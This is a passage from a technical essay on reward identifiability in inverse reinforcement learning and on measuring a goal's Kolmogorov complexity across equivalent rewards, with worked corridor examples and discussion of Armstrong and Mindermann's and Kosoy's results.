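We want another reward that is equivalent at 0.8 but gives pushing an average of −1 if the door opens only 70% of the time. Let x be the reward when the door opens and y the reward when it sticks. Then

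0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8
0.7x + 0.3y = −1.

The solution is x = 4.4 and y = −13.6. The table compares this reward with the original and with two others, both from shaping with a potential of 10 inside and 0 outside. The "shaped" reward gives a separate value for each outcome. The "by action" reward replaces the two values for pushing with their average at 0.8.

| Reward | Door opens | Door sticks | Wait | Value of pushing at 0.8 | Value of pushing at 0.7 | Value of waiting |
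|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Shaped | −9 | −1 | −1 | −9.02 | −9.04 | −10 |
| Redistributed | 4.4 | −13.6 | 0 | 0.98 | −1.37 | 0 |
| By action | −7.4 | −7.4 | −1 | −9.02 | −10.14 | −10 |

(The values assume that the agent keeps pushing until it gets out, or waits forever.)

At 0.8, pushing beats waiting by 0.98 under all four rewards, so watching the agent would not distinguish them. At 0.7, an agent with the original or shaped reward still pushes, while an agent with either of the others waits inside forever.

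The two equations have a solution for any average, not just −1, because the two pairs of probabilities differ. Skalse and colleagues' result from the previous section states this in general terms, that redistribution can produce any average wherever the transition probabilities change. If they change everywhere, the observed behaviour places no limit on what a reward from the class might favour in the new environment.

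The change in the environment can be tiny, but the smaller it is, the larger the rewards have to be. In the example, x and y differ by 18, which is the desired change in the average, 1.8, divided by the change in probability, 0.1. If the probability changed only from 0.8 to 0.799, x and y would have to differ by 1,800. The theorem is therefore less alarming if there is reason to believe that rewards are small. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, changing the probability from 0.8 to 0.7 can move an average by at most 0.2.

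Letting the reward depend only on the state and action rules out redistribution, but shaping then no longer carries over safely to every environment. The "by action" reward is an example, because the average potential in its shaping term changes with the door. Which kind of ambiguity causes trouble therefore depends on the notation, since shaping does carry over safely when rewards can also depend on the outcome, but redistribution doesn't.

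### Watching in more than one environment

If rewards that are equivalent in one environment lead to different behaviour in another, an observer can narrow the class by watching the agent in both. An observer who sees the agent push at 0.7 as well as at 0.8 can reject the "redistributed" and "by action" rewards from the table.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the extreme case in which an observer can build any environment on a fixed set of states and watch a perfect planner act in it. Rewards depend only on the state. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they give the same optimal policies in every environment and at every discount, and prove that such rewards can differ only by positive scaling and an added constant. They regard this remaining ambiguity as a matter of units, like the choice between dollars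 and cents.

The number of environments their method needs grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed in each reward. The observer first finds the best state with a knockout tournament. In each environment the agent can stay in one state forever or switch to another, and its choice shows which of the two it prefers. Every round halves the number of candidates, and a similar tournament finds the worst state. For each other state, the observer then builds the lottery from the previous example into the environment. The agent can stay in that state or take a gamble that sends it to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjusting α until the agent is indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Since all states can go through this search at once and each round halves the error, ten rounds give every reward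 to within a thousandth.

Few observers can redesign the environment in this way, so Amin and Singh also study one who can only add walls to a 10 × 10 grid. One square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. They tried 100 mazes, each on its own, with a range of settings for a standard inference method. Even the best combination of maze and settings misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. They also prove that an observer who can use several mazes, and who chooses each one greedily to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible, needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

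With noisy agents, two environments can be enough. Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward but different discounts or transition probabilities. Their condition concerns two functions of the state, w for the first environment and w̃ for the second, that satisfy

w(s) − γE[w(S')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(S')]

for every state and action, where the tildes mark the second environment. If this always forces at least one of the two functions to be constant, the pair is "value-distinguishing", and the two policies fix the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition in terms of shaping: identification fails if one can shape the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second and end up with the same function.

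The corridor passes this test with discounts of 0.9 and 0.8. Comparing left and right in each state shows that 0.9w − 0.8w̃ has the same value c in all five states. By the condition, w − w̃ also equals c everywhere, and both equations can hold only if w and w̃ are constant. So an observer can tell the sparse reward from the shaped one by watching a patient agent and a less patient one that have the same reward and known noise.

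It fails with a single discount and two versions of the corridor that differ only in whether the last step is slippery. A potential that is zero in state 3 and at the exit then has the same effect in both versions, whatever its values in states 0, 1 and 2. The second environment determines only one of the four unknown numbers, because the observer can learn only where the environments differ.

The result for different transition probabilities is weaker if the reward can depend on the next state. Cao and colleagues write the reward as a function of state and action, and say that letting it depend on the next state adds nothing in a fixed environment, but it does matter across several environments. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping that assigns a reward to each outcome separately leaves behaviour unchanged under *all* transition probabilities, so no set of environments with the same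 discount can remove it. Observing more environments can remove the ambiguity from redistribution, but an action with ten possible outcomes has ten unknown rewards and each environment supplies only one average of them, so the observer needs at least ten environments.

In the example of the sticky door, an observer who allows only rewards by state and action finds exactly one that explains a noisy agent's choices at both 0.8 and 0.7. It gives −1/9 for every move made inside, whether the agent pushes or waits. This is the original reward after shaping with a potential of 10/9 inside, and it would rank policies in the same way as the original for any door. The answer is unique mainly because a reward by state and action cannot express "1 for getting out".

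Observing behaviour under a second discount removes the ambiguity from shaping, since the shaping terms cancel completely at only one discount. But the observer has to know both discounts, and they can't be too close. Cao and colleagues note that when a pair of environments only just passes their test, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines the case where the discounts are unknown. In its toy domain with two experts, every pair of discounts on a fine grid had a reward that reproduced both experts' behaviour, and about 40% of these rewards did poorly on new tasks.

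A deadline can help identify a reward in the same way a second environment can. With one move left, an agent cares only about the immediate reward, and the previous section showed that such an agent behaves differently under the sparse and shaped rewards. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) study when the behaviour of agents with deadlines in deterministic environments determines the reward of every state and action up to a constant. Cao and colleagues extend their result, and one of the sufficient conditions is that the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state within d moves. The corridor meets this condition with d equal to 4, because the wall lets the agent stay where it starts. A deadline of five moves or more is therefore enough, as long as the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows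 what the final state is worth.

Randomness in the environment can prevent behaviour from revealing the reward function. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which every action leads to a random state. An agent there might value one state far above the rest, but it would act just like an agent that values all states equally, because it can do nothing to reach the state it prefers.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) seeks a reward that works across a given set of environments, rather than the exact reward. The observer first watches demonstrations in each environment to get a rough estimate, then repeatedly picks the environment whose best policy depends most on parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The worst loss across the set then falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, at a rate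 that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. In environments outside the set, some error can remain however many demonstrations the observer sees. The guarantees also assume that the observer knows the noise level and the features from which the reward is built.

A reward doesn't always have to be fully identified to transfer. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that observing behaviour in environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantees transfer even when part of the reward stays unknown. Other players can also limit what an observer learns. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that observing a single fixed pair of policies, one for each player, can leave the reward too uncertain to predict how a player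 would respond to a different opponent.

### Which class to count

If two rewards lead to the same behaviour, any number calculated from that behaviour, including a measure of complexity, must be the same for both. In the simple code from the first section, the sparse reward takes 11 bits and the shaped one takes 91. Someone who has only watched the agent in the original corridor has no grounds for preferring either figure as the complexity of the agent's reward. They can give a number to the whole class of equivalent rewards, such as the length of its shortest member, but not to the particular function that the agent has.

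Even the shortest equivalent reward can mislead in a new environment. Suppose the corridor has a trapdoor between states 2 and 3 that leads to a cellar with no way back. The agent's reward is 1 for reaching the exit and −5 for falling into the cellar. Because the trapdoor is bolted shut, the −5 has no effect on behaviour, so the shortest equivalent reward leaves it out.

The shortened reward described the agent's goal well while the trapdoor was shut. If someone removes the bolt, going right from state 2 drops the agent into the cellar with probability 0.2. Under the shortened reward, going right is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so an observer would predict that the agent goes right. Under the agent's actual reward, going right is worth 0.72 − 1 = −0.28, so the agent stays where it is.

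An observer who wants a description that holds both with and without the bolt has to use a smaller class, containing only rewards equivalent to the agent's in both cases. This raises the bit count. Each entry in the code now has to include the next state as well, because a move can have two outcomes. With six states and two actions there are 72 combinations, so an entry takes about 6 bits for the move and 8 for the value. The shortest reward for the bolted corridor has one entry and takes 14 bits. No single entry fits both versions, so the shortest reward that fits both has two entries and takes 28 bits.

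In general, adding environments can remove rewards from the class but never add any, so the length of the shortest member can only stay the same or increase. A measure of a goal's complexity therefore means little unless the range of environments and discounts is stated, and a fair comparison of two goals requires the same range for both.

A cautious definition would require two rewards to be equivalent at every discount. The sparse and shaped rewards would then no longer be equivalent, and the 80 bits of hints about the way to the exit would count as part of the goal. That seems wrong for an agent that will only ever plan at a discount of 0.9, but it may be right for one whose discount might rise to 0.92, because the two rewards then lead to different behaviour.

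The observer's claim should determine the range of environments. "It wants to get out of this corridor" is about only one environment, so the wide class of equivalent reward functions, with its low count, is appropriate. "It wants to get out of buildings" is a prediction about other corridors too, including ones with trapdoors, so the reward functions in the class must be equivalent in all of them. The observer should settle the range before counting. Otherwise they could use the low count from the narrow claim to support the broad one.

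## Should a goal's complexity be the minimum over its equivalence class?

If an observer can't tell which reward function in an equivalence class an agent has, the observer needs one complexity value for the whole class. The easiest option is to measure the complexity of whichever reward function someone wrote down. Another is to find the shortest member of the class and use its length, which is called the class complexity. The observer could also agree with others on a representative for each class, such as the member in which moving left never gives a reward, and always measure that one.

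The last option, based on probability, gives each reward function R′ in the class a weight of 2^(−K(R′)), so each extra bit halves the weight. It then adds up the weights of all members and converts the total, W, back into bits as −log₂ W.

The table shows these scores for the corridor, using the simple code that uses about 11.3 bits for each non-zero reward. Two reward functions count as equivalent here if they have the same policy order.

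| Score, in bits | Starting from the sparse reward | Starting from the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 11 | 91 |
| Shortest member | 11 | 11 |
| Representative: left never pays, largest reward is 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Total weight | 4 | 4 |

The total weight gives a lower number because the code has 127 positive values for the exit, all of which produce the same policy order. These members take 11.3 bits each, so together they weigh as much as a single member of 4.3 bits, and longer members add almost nothing.

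### No longest member

Counting the reward as written gives equivalent rewards different complexities, and the difference can be arbitrarily large if rewards can have any number of digits. Random digits in the entries for impossible moves can then make a member of the equivalence class arbitrarily long, and so can shaping alone. In the simple code, no reward in the corridor can take more than about 91 bits, but only because the code allows 256 values.

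Suppose we shape the sparse reward with a potential that is zero everywhere except in state 2, where it is a number with 1,000 random digits. The reward for moving left from state 3 is then 0.9 times that number, so a program that prints the shaped reward needs only a short extra instruction, dividing this entry by 0.9, to recover the digits. The digits contain about 3,322 bits, and almost certainly no program much shorter than that prints them. The shortest program for the shaped reward must therefore also take about 3,322 bits, up to a constant. A million random digits would make it about a thousand times longer without changing the policy order.

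So the class has no maximum to use as its score, and an average doesn't work either. For any n, at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs have n bits or fewer, so only finitely many members are that short, while infinitely many are longer. A minimum always exists, because every nonempty set of non-negative whole numbers has a smallest member.

Taking the minimum requires at least one member with a finite description. There are only as many programs as there are whole numbers, but a potential can take any real value, so most real-valued members have no program that prints them. From here on, all rewards, transition probabilities and discounts are therefore rational numbers, which a program can read and write in full as fractions. This excludes a few classes that seem harmless. For example, if a corridor has two exits worth 1 and √2, scaling and shaping may not be able to make both values rational. A program can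 keep printing digits of √2 indefinitely, but no program can decide in every case whether two such expansions are equal, which makes equivalence hard to check. Replacing √2 with 1.41421 avoids the problem but slightly changes the goal.

Jenner and Gleave have already used the minimum to make learned rewards readable. They search among all shaped versions of a reward for the one with the lowest "cost", where a low cost might mean that most rewards are near zero. In one test, they added random shaping to the reward for a simple goal in a 10 × 10 grid, and the search returned something close to the original. Their cost measures how easy a reward is to read rather than how many bits it takes, but they too choose the best member of the class over the given one.

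### Why a fixed representative comes close to the minimum

A representative is easier to work with than a minimum because finding it doesn't require searching an infinite class. It is also nearly as short, provided that a reasonably short program can find it.

Let c be a canonicalisation, a rule that sends every member of a class to the same representative. Suppose that c is computable and that c(R) is in R's class. For the corridor, such a rule can work up from state 0, choosing each potential so that moving left gives zero reward, and then divide by the largest remaining absolute reward. If every remaining reward is zero, the rule leaves them unchanged. Given the shaped reward, the rule adds potentials of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in states 0 to 3 and returns the sparse reward. Dividing by the largest absolute reward keeps all the numbers rational, whereas dividing by the Euclidean length of the reward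 table, another common way to remove the scale, could introduce a square root.

The argument takes three steps.

1. The representative c(R) belongs to the class, so the minimum is at most K(c(R)).
2. Take any other member R′. Since c(R′) is the same representative, one way to print it is to run the shortest program for R′ and apply c to the output. So K(c(R)) = K(c(R′)) ≤ K(R′) + K(c) + O(1), where O(1) stands for a constant that doesn't depend on the reward. It covers the few instructions that join the two programs.
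3. The second step holds for every member, so it holds for the shortest one.

Together they give

min K(R′) ≤ K(c(R)) ≤ min K(R′) + K(c) + O(1).

The representative can therefore be longer than the shortest member by at most the length of the program for c, plus a constant. Both conditions on c matter. A rule that sends every reward to zero would pass the second step, but its output wouldn't belong to the class, so we couldn't infer anything about the minimum from its length.

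The size of c matters too. If someone picked a representative with a billion random digits in its potential, the inequality would still hold, but only because the program for c would have to contain those digits.

### The total weight agrees as well

For the weights to behave like probabilities, they must not add up to more than 1. This requires a version of K in which no program is the beginning of another. If a computer reads random bits from a fair coin until they form a complete program, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Because of the restriction, these probabilities add up to at most 1. Vitányi (2012) notes in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* that the sum would be infinite with ordinary programs. The restriction lengthens the shortest program for a string only by an amount that grows at most logarithmically with the string's length.

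Let m(x) be the probability that the random program prints x. Leonid Levin's coding theorem connects this to K:

−log₂ m(x) = K(x) + O(1).

One direction is immediate, because the shortest program for x alone contributes 2^(−K(x)) to m(x). The other direction is that any x that random programs often print must have a short program. We can give each x its own stretch of the interval from 0 to 1, with a length proportional to m(x). Roughly ten binary digits are enough to locate a point in a stretch of length 1/1,024, so those digits can serve as a program for that x.

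Nobody can compute m(x) exactly. One can only run all programs side by side, which gives an estimate for x that rises as more of them halt. The proof in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) therefore gives x a new, larger stretch each time its estimate passes another power of two. The abandoned stretches waste some space, but each is half as long as the next, so everything still fits if all the stretches are made somewhat shorter. The resulting program has at most −log₂ m(x) + 4 bits, not counting the fixed program that reads it.

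To apply this to a class of rewards, change the computer so that whenever a random program prints a reward function, the computer applies c to it. Every member of the class now leads to the same output, c(R), so the computer prints c(R) with probability at least W. Vitányi's version of the theorem covers any such modified computer and adds the length of the modification to the bill. That gives K(c(R)) ≤ −log₂ W + K(c) + O(1). Since W also includes the shortest member's own weight, −log₂ W can't be greater than the minimum. So the three scores line up:

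−log₂ W ≤ min K(R′) ≤ K(c(R)) ≤ −log₂ W + K(c) + O(1).

Whichever of the three an observer picks, the answer changes by at most K(c) plus a constant.

### The environment inside the constant

K(c) is small in the corridor, but it can be large in other environments. Consider a maze of a million squares with randomly placed walls and a reward of 1 for reaching the exit. Whether two rewards are equivalent depends on which moves are possible, so computing c requires a map of the walls. Unless the map is given as input, the program for c must contain it, which takes about a million bits. The three scores are then guaranteed to agree only to within about a million bits, which is useless for a reward that takes about twenty bits to describe.

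The remedy is to give every program the environment E for free, meaning the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount. K(R|E) is then the length of the shortest program that prints R when it can read E. A single canonicalisation can now serve all finite environments. Skalse and colleagues describe one that subtracts the value of some fixed policy, and for rational inputs this only takes solving a set of linear equations. Its program has the same length for the corridor and for the maze, so the result becomes

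−log₂ W_E ≤ min K(R′|E) ≤ K(c(R)|E) ≤ −log₂ W_E + K(c) + O(1),

where W_E adds up the weights 2^(−K(R′|E)) and neither K(c) nor the constant depends on the environment.

The weights have to come from a computer that reads E from the start. Vitányi proves that the coding theorem fails if the conditional probability is instead defined in the usual way, as the joint probability of the reward and the environment divided by the probability of the environment.

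Supplying the environment E also changes the description lengths of individual members of the class. If the maze reward is shaped by distance to the exit, the resulting reward table depends on the walls, so without E, a program that prints it may need to include much of the map. With E, a short program can compute the distances, so the shaped reward's description is only slightly longer than the sparse one's. Random potentials still add as much length as before, because knowing the walls doesn't help predict their digits.

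### A number nobody can compute

When a computable canonicalisation c exists, taking the minimum of K over an equivalence class adds no new difficulty, even though K is uncomputable and the class contains infinitely many strings. An observer can run all programs in parallel and, whenever one prints a reward function R′, check whether c(R′) = c(R). If so, R′ belongs to the class, and the program's length is an upper bound on the class complexity. The lowest bound found so far eventually reaches the true minimum, though the observer never learns when this has happened.

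In practice it is quicker to compress the representative, c(R). Any program that prints c(R) gives an upper bound on the complexity of the whole class. Lower bounds are much harder to find, so although a short program can support the claim that a goal is simple, the claim that it is complicated usually rests on nobody having found such a program.

### Constants in a small corridor

The inequalities constrain little in the five-state corridor. A program that solves for the potentials would probably take a few hundred bits in an ordinary programming language, while the sparse reward takes 11. Agreement to within a few hundred bits would allow almost any ranking of goals in an environment this small.

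One reply is to refuse to rank goals whose complexity scores are close. Armstrong and Mindermann do this for pairs of a reward and a planner, calling two pairs "of comparable complexity" if their complexities differ by no more than a fixed constant. They also use an argument like the one above. A short program turns any explanation of a policy into one particular explanation, so that explanation must be nearly as short as the shortest one.

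Each representative exceeds its class's minimum by between 0 and K(c) + O(1) bits, so the difference between two goals in the same environment is also off by at most K(c) + O(1) bits. An error of that size hardly matters when the gap between the goals is 40,000 bits, but it could reverse a gap of 80. Anyone comparing goals in small environments has to choose a language explicitly, as with the simple code for the corridor, and accept that the result holds only for that language.

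### Codes that people can actually use

Choosing a simple code creates another problem. The proof relies on attaching the instructions c to any program, but a list of non-zero entries has no room for them, so the theorem doesn't hold for it.

Suppose we represent the corridor's goal by the equivalent reward function that gives zero reward for going right. The sparse reward then becomes a set of penalties for going left: 0.0729 in state 0, 0.1539 in state 1, 0.171 in state 2 and 0.19 in state 3. This reward has the same policy order, but it has four entries instead of one. Even if 8 bits were enough for each value, it would take 45 bits instead of 11. In a corridor of a thousand states, it would have 999 entries and take about 19,000 bits instead of 19. In a general programming language, the description length would barely change, since a short rule generates all the penalties.

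The wrong representative can even reverse a comparison. Take a second goal that gives a reward of −1 for moving left from state 0 or state 1 and has no other rewards. No equivalent reward has fewer than two entries, so its class complexity is 23 bits, twice that of reaching the exit. Moving right already has zero reward under this goal, so it is its own representative and still takes 23 bits. Reaching the exit now takes 45 bits, which makes it the more complex goal by this representative even though it is the simpler one by the minimum.

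With a practical code, it therefore makes sense to search the class for the minimum, as Jenner and Gleave do, rather than rely on a representative. The minimum also depends on the code's quirks. In the table at the start, the minimum exceeded the total-weight score by 7 bits because the code uses 8 bits for the value of the exit, even though only the sign of that value matters. A code that always set the largest reward to 1 would save those bits for every goal with a single entry.

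*The EL Theorem* (2019) gives some reason to worry less about gaps of this kind. It applies to weights that a program can compute, such as those of a practical code. If a finite set has a large total weight, at least one member has a short description given the weights, unless the set is very unusual. In the corridor, "the exit, with the first positive value in the code" would be such a description.

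### Classes with many short members

The minimum does not reflect how many members a class has. A goal that can be written in a billion fairly short ways should perhaps count as more plausible than a goal with a single slightly shorter description. *Sets Have Simple Members* (Epstein and Levin, 2011) raises this as a difficulty for Occam's razor. The simplest objects each have the highest probability, but there might be so many complicated ones that the simplest make up little of the total probability.

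If the canonicalisation c is computable, the total-weight score can't be much lower than the minimum. Suppose the shortest member of a class takes 100 bits and about a billion others take 120 bits each. Their combined weight is about a thousand times that of the shortest member, which would lower the total-weight score to about 90 bits. A computer that applies c to random programs would then print the class's representative about a thousand times as often as it would from the 100-bit program alone. By the coding theorem, the representative must have a program of about 90 bits plus K(c) and a constant. If those extras come to less than 10 bits, the representative takes fewer than 100 bits, which contradicts the assumption about the shortest member. If they come to more, the theory doesn't rule out the 10-bit gap.

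Without a canonicalisation, the gap between the minimum and the total-weight score can be enormous. Muchnik, Shen and Vyugin (2012), in *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory*, give the example of the set of all n-bit strings that have no description much shorter than n bits. With n = 1,000, describing any one member takes about 1,000 bits. But nearly all 1,000-bit strings belong to the set, so a random program that specifies the number 1,000 and then copies out that many coin tosses will almost certainly print a member. The total-weight score is therefore only about the number of bits needed to specify 1,000.

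Epstein and Levin prove that such sets are exotic. For any finite set D,

min K(x) ≤ −log₂ M(D) + I(D : H),

up to terms that grow only logarithmically, where the minimum runs over members x of D and M(D) is their combined weight. H is the complete record of which programs eventually halt, a record that no program can produce. I(D : H) is the number of bits that having this record would save someone describing D. Levin (2014), in *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements*, argues that no process, natural or artificial, generates sets for which this number is large. Muchnik and colleagues' example is such a set, because picking out the strings without short descriptions requires knowing which short programs halt.

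The idea behind the proof is to draw a long list of strings at random, each with a probability equal to its weight. If D has a combined weight of 2⁻ᵏ, a list of 10 × 2ᵏ draws misses it only about once in 22,000 tries. Any member of D on the list can then be described by its position, which takes about k + 3.3 bits. A random list would take far too long to describe, but since it hits nearly every set of that weight, there must be a list with a short description that does too. The sets that this list misses are atypical, and a set can stay atypical for every simple way of generating sets only if it contains a lot of information about H.

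Finite environments with rational numbers always have a computable canonicalisation for the policy order, so this theorem isn't necessary for them. It becomes useful when equivalence is undecidable. For example, a corridor might have twenty side doors, each of which opens only if a computer beside it finishes running a certain program. A reward behind a door that never opens makes no difference to the policy order. Any method that could decide which rewards are equivalent in every such corridor could also decide which programs halt, so no such method exists.

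The minimum is still close to the total weight in this corridor. If we know how many of the twenty programs halt, we can find out which ones do by running them all until that many have stopped. This number takes less than 5 bits. The theorem covers finite sets and an equivalence class is infinite, so we consider only the members that fit into, say, a million bits when written out in full. A program can list them all given the environment, the million-bit limit and those 5 bits. The set therefore contains very little information about H beyond what the environment already supplies, and Levin notes that the theorem still holds when every program can read the same extra input. For these members, the two scores can differ by only a few bits, apart from the logarithmic terms and the constant.

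### A system that stores one particular member

Suppose an engineer inspects an agent and finds the shaped reward stored as a table. The table takes 91 bits in the simple code, and it may seem wrong to report its complexity as 11 bits just because a shorter, equivalent table exists.

The answer depends on what the complexity is meant to measure. If the engineer wants to know how much memory the reward occupies, 91 is right. But if a second agent stores the sparse reward, and both agents plan perfectly with a discount of 0.9, they rank all policies the same way. The first agent's goal is therefore no more complicated than the second's, even though its table is longer.

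Sometimes the choice of which version to store does affect behaviour, as with an agent that looks only one step ahead. The engineer should then take the minimum over a smaller class, containing only rewards that lead this kind of planner to the same behaviour. The score may well be higher, but only because the extra entries affect what the agent does.

The objection has more force when the question is how likely an agent is to have a certain goal. Suppose a process produces agents and picks the stored reward R′ with probability 2^(−K(R′)). The probability that it picks some version of a goal is W, the sum of these probabilities over the goal's equivalence class. Since −log₂ W is close to the minimum complexity in the class, that minimum gives roughly the right answer even though each agent stores one particular member. The survey *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a reason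 to start from these probabilities when one knows nothing about the process. Up to a constant factor, they are at least as high for every object as those of any other distribution that a program can approximate from below.

But that constant factor can be large, and a real process may be strongly biased towards some reward functions. If the process keeps the agents that learn fastest, it will favour shaped rewards far more than their length would suggest, and it may favour goals that are easy to shape over goals that are short. Anyone who knows this should add up the probabilities the process actually gives to the members of each class, because neither the minimum nor the total of 2^(−K(R′)) gives those probabilities.

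## Does the minimum still tell a goal from a mere description of behaviour?

The length of the shortest member of an equivalence class is a sensible measure of one goal's complexity. But many different goals fit the same behaviour, so an observer who sees only behaviour also has to choose among goals. The obvious rule, picking the simplest goal that fits, adds a second minimum, taken over goals rather than over ways of writing one goal. Whether this minimum is low or high, the observer may learn nothing about goals from it.

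### The simplest goal that fits

Suppose a goal fits an agent if the agent's policy is one of the goal's optimal policies. The zero reward then fits every agent, because it makes all policies optimal. It is also about as short as a reward function can be, since the simple code for the corridor needs no entries to write it. Under this rule, the zero reward is therefore every agent's simplest goal.

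The observer can exclude the zero reward by requiring the policy to be the only optimal one. The policy-copying reward, which is 1 when the agent does what the policy does and 0 otherwise, meets this requirement if the agent receives rewards forever. With γ = 0.9, always copying the policy gives a discounted return of 10, and departing from it on the first move only gives 9.

In the corridor it fails, because the rewards stop at the exit. Copying "always right" from state 0 earns 3.439, while moving back and forth between states 0 and 1 earns 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.263. The remedy is to charge 1 for every departure and pay nothing for copying. An agent that follows the policy then loses nothing and every other agent loses something, in any environment and at any discount. (For an agent that earns rewards forever, the two versions differ by a constant on every move, which is shaping.)

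This reward makes the second minimum useless. Let E be a finite environment specified by rational numbers, and let π be a deterministic policy. Every program receives E as input, and E doesn't count towards the program's length. Let m(π) be the length of the shortest program for a reward function that makes π the only optimal policy.

1. A program for π becomes a program for the policy-copying reward with one more instruction, "charge 1 for anything else". So m(π) ≤ K(π|E) + O(1).
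2. A fixed program can solve any finite environment. Given a reward function with π as its only optimal policy, the solver prints π. So K(π|E) ≤ m(π) + O(1).

Together these give

m(π) = K(π|E) + O(1).

The simplest goal is therefore as complex as the behaviour, up to a constant. An agent that walks into the wall forever gets a very low complexity. An agent that picked its moves in a thousand-state corridor by tossing 999 coins gets about 999 bits, as if it had an elaborate goal. Taking the minimum within each equivalence class first makes no difference, because any reward function equivalent to one that fits the behaviour also fits it.

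This also undermines the opening comparison, where "it pursues R" took 19 bits and a list of the agent's moves took 999. The list was long only because the observer wrote it out in full. A goal together with a solver is itself a program for the behaviour, so the shortest such program is at most a constant longer.

The simple code for the corridor partly avoids the collapse. In this code, the policy-copying reward for "always right" has four entries and takes 45 bits, and no equivalent reward has fewer entries. The sparse reward takes 11 bits. But this difference remains only because the code cannot express "copy this list". Xu and Rivera's use of sparsity as a proxy for simplicity benefits from the same limitation, which a richer language would remove.

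Vanessa Kosoy ran into this problem when she tried to define goal-directed behaviour. She wanted to require a policy to be much more complex than the agent's utility function U (its total discounted reward) and its prior ζ (its initial beliefs about the environment) together. But the policy can be described as "the optimal policy for U and ζ", and that description has length K(U) + K(ζ) + O(1). She counts the complexity of the agent's beliefs, whereas the derivation above takes the environment as given, but the obstacle is the same.

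### When the planner is unknown too

So far the observer has known that the agent plans perfectly. People don't plan perfectly, so Armstrong and Mindermann try to infer a reward function R and a planner p together. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π.

With no restriction on planners, every reward function fits every policy π, because some planner ignores its input and outputs π. This matters for a machine that tries to infer what a person wants and act on it. The machine's regret is how much less return it gets than the best policy would, measured by the person's actual reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever policy the machine follows, some possible reward function gives it at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

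A preference for simple explanations usually helps with problems of this kind. Here, three pairs that explain nothing are almost as simple as any pair can be:

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | The agent wants nothing and goes right anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for copying π, 0 otherwise | The agent likes each step to the right |
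| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for copying π, 0 otherwise | The agent dislikes each step to the right and always does what it dislikes |

The reason is the same as for canonical representatives. Running the shortest pair's planner on its reward gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the three pairs in the table.

The length of the instructions depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if these conversions, and the reversal of both signs in a pair, never add more than c bits. The result is a theorem for any such language. The claim that ordinary languages have a small c is a judgement, but a plausible one. For example, finding the best action takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

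Reversing the sign of the reward creates a different problem. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. The pair (−p, −R) then gives the same policy as (p, R), because the minus signs cancel, and has almost the same complexity. "It wants to get out and plans well" and "it wants to stay in and picks the worst plan" are therefore about equally simple explanations of the walk to the exit, although their reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders. Taking the minimum over equivalent rewards cannot help, because R and −R belong to different classes of nearly equal complexity.

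In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice calls with a strong hand. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confident play that his hand is stronger. In this situation, the reward for winning money is exactly the negative of the reward for flattering Bob. Someone who could read the program Alice runs might see whether it estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his behaviour, but they would have to be sure that a variable named "cards" stands for the cards.

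Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal support, that the pair we would call correct is *more* complex than the three in the table, but the theorem doesn't prove this. They argue, for example, that a correct pair must specify how far each of a person's decisions falls short of that person's goals. People asked to think of the last digits of their social security number, for instance, are influenced by that number when deciding what to pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating preferences from mistakes.

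However, a complicated pair could be the shortest way to generate the policy. Human behaviour is complicated, and if its shortest description uses the person's real preferences and biases, the three pairs in the table would all be slightly longer than the real one. So the real pair has to be shown to be more complex than the policy, not just complex. The best argument that it is comes from the biases, because the pair determines how large each mistake is. If no short program can work this out from the policy alone, the pair must contain extra bits. Whether such a program exists is an open question, so the conjecture could fail, though the sign reversal would remain even then.

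Counting computing time as part of complexity doesn't exclude the three pairs either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider Kt, which adds the logarithm of the running time to a program's length, and KT, which adds the running time itself. The planner that always outputs π takes no longer than π. The simple greedy planner runs π once for each possible action to find the one with reward 1, but a slightly longer version can detect this kind of reward and run π just once.

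Others have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to have similar complexity. That excludes all three pairs, but a pair can still meet this requirement by copying π through the planner in states 0 and 1 and through the reward in states 2 and 3. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a sensible planner or a plausible reward, which observation alone can't supply.

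### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy keeps the rational planner and changes what the observer compares. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

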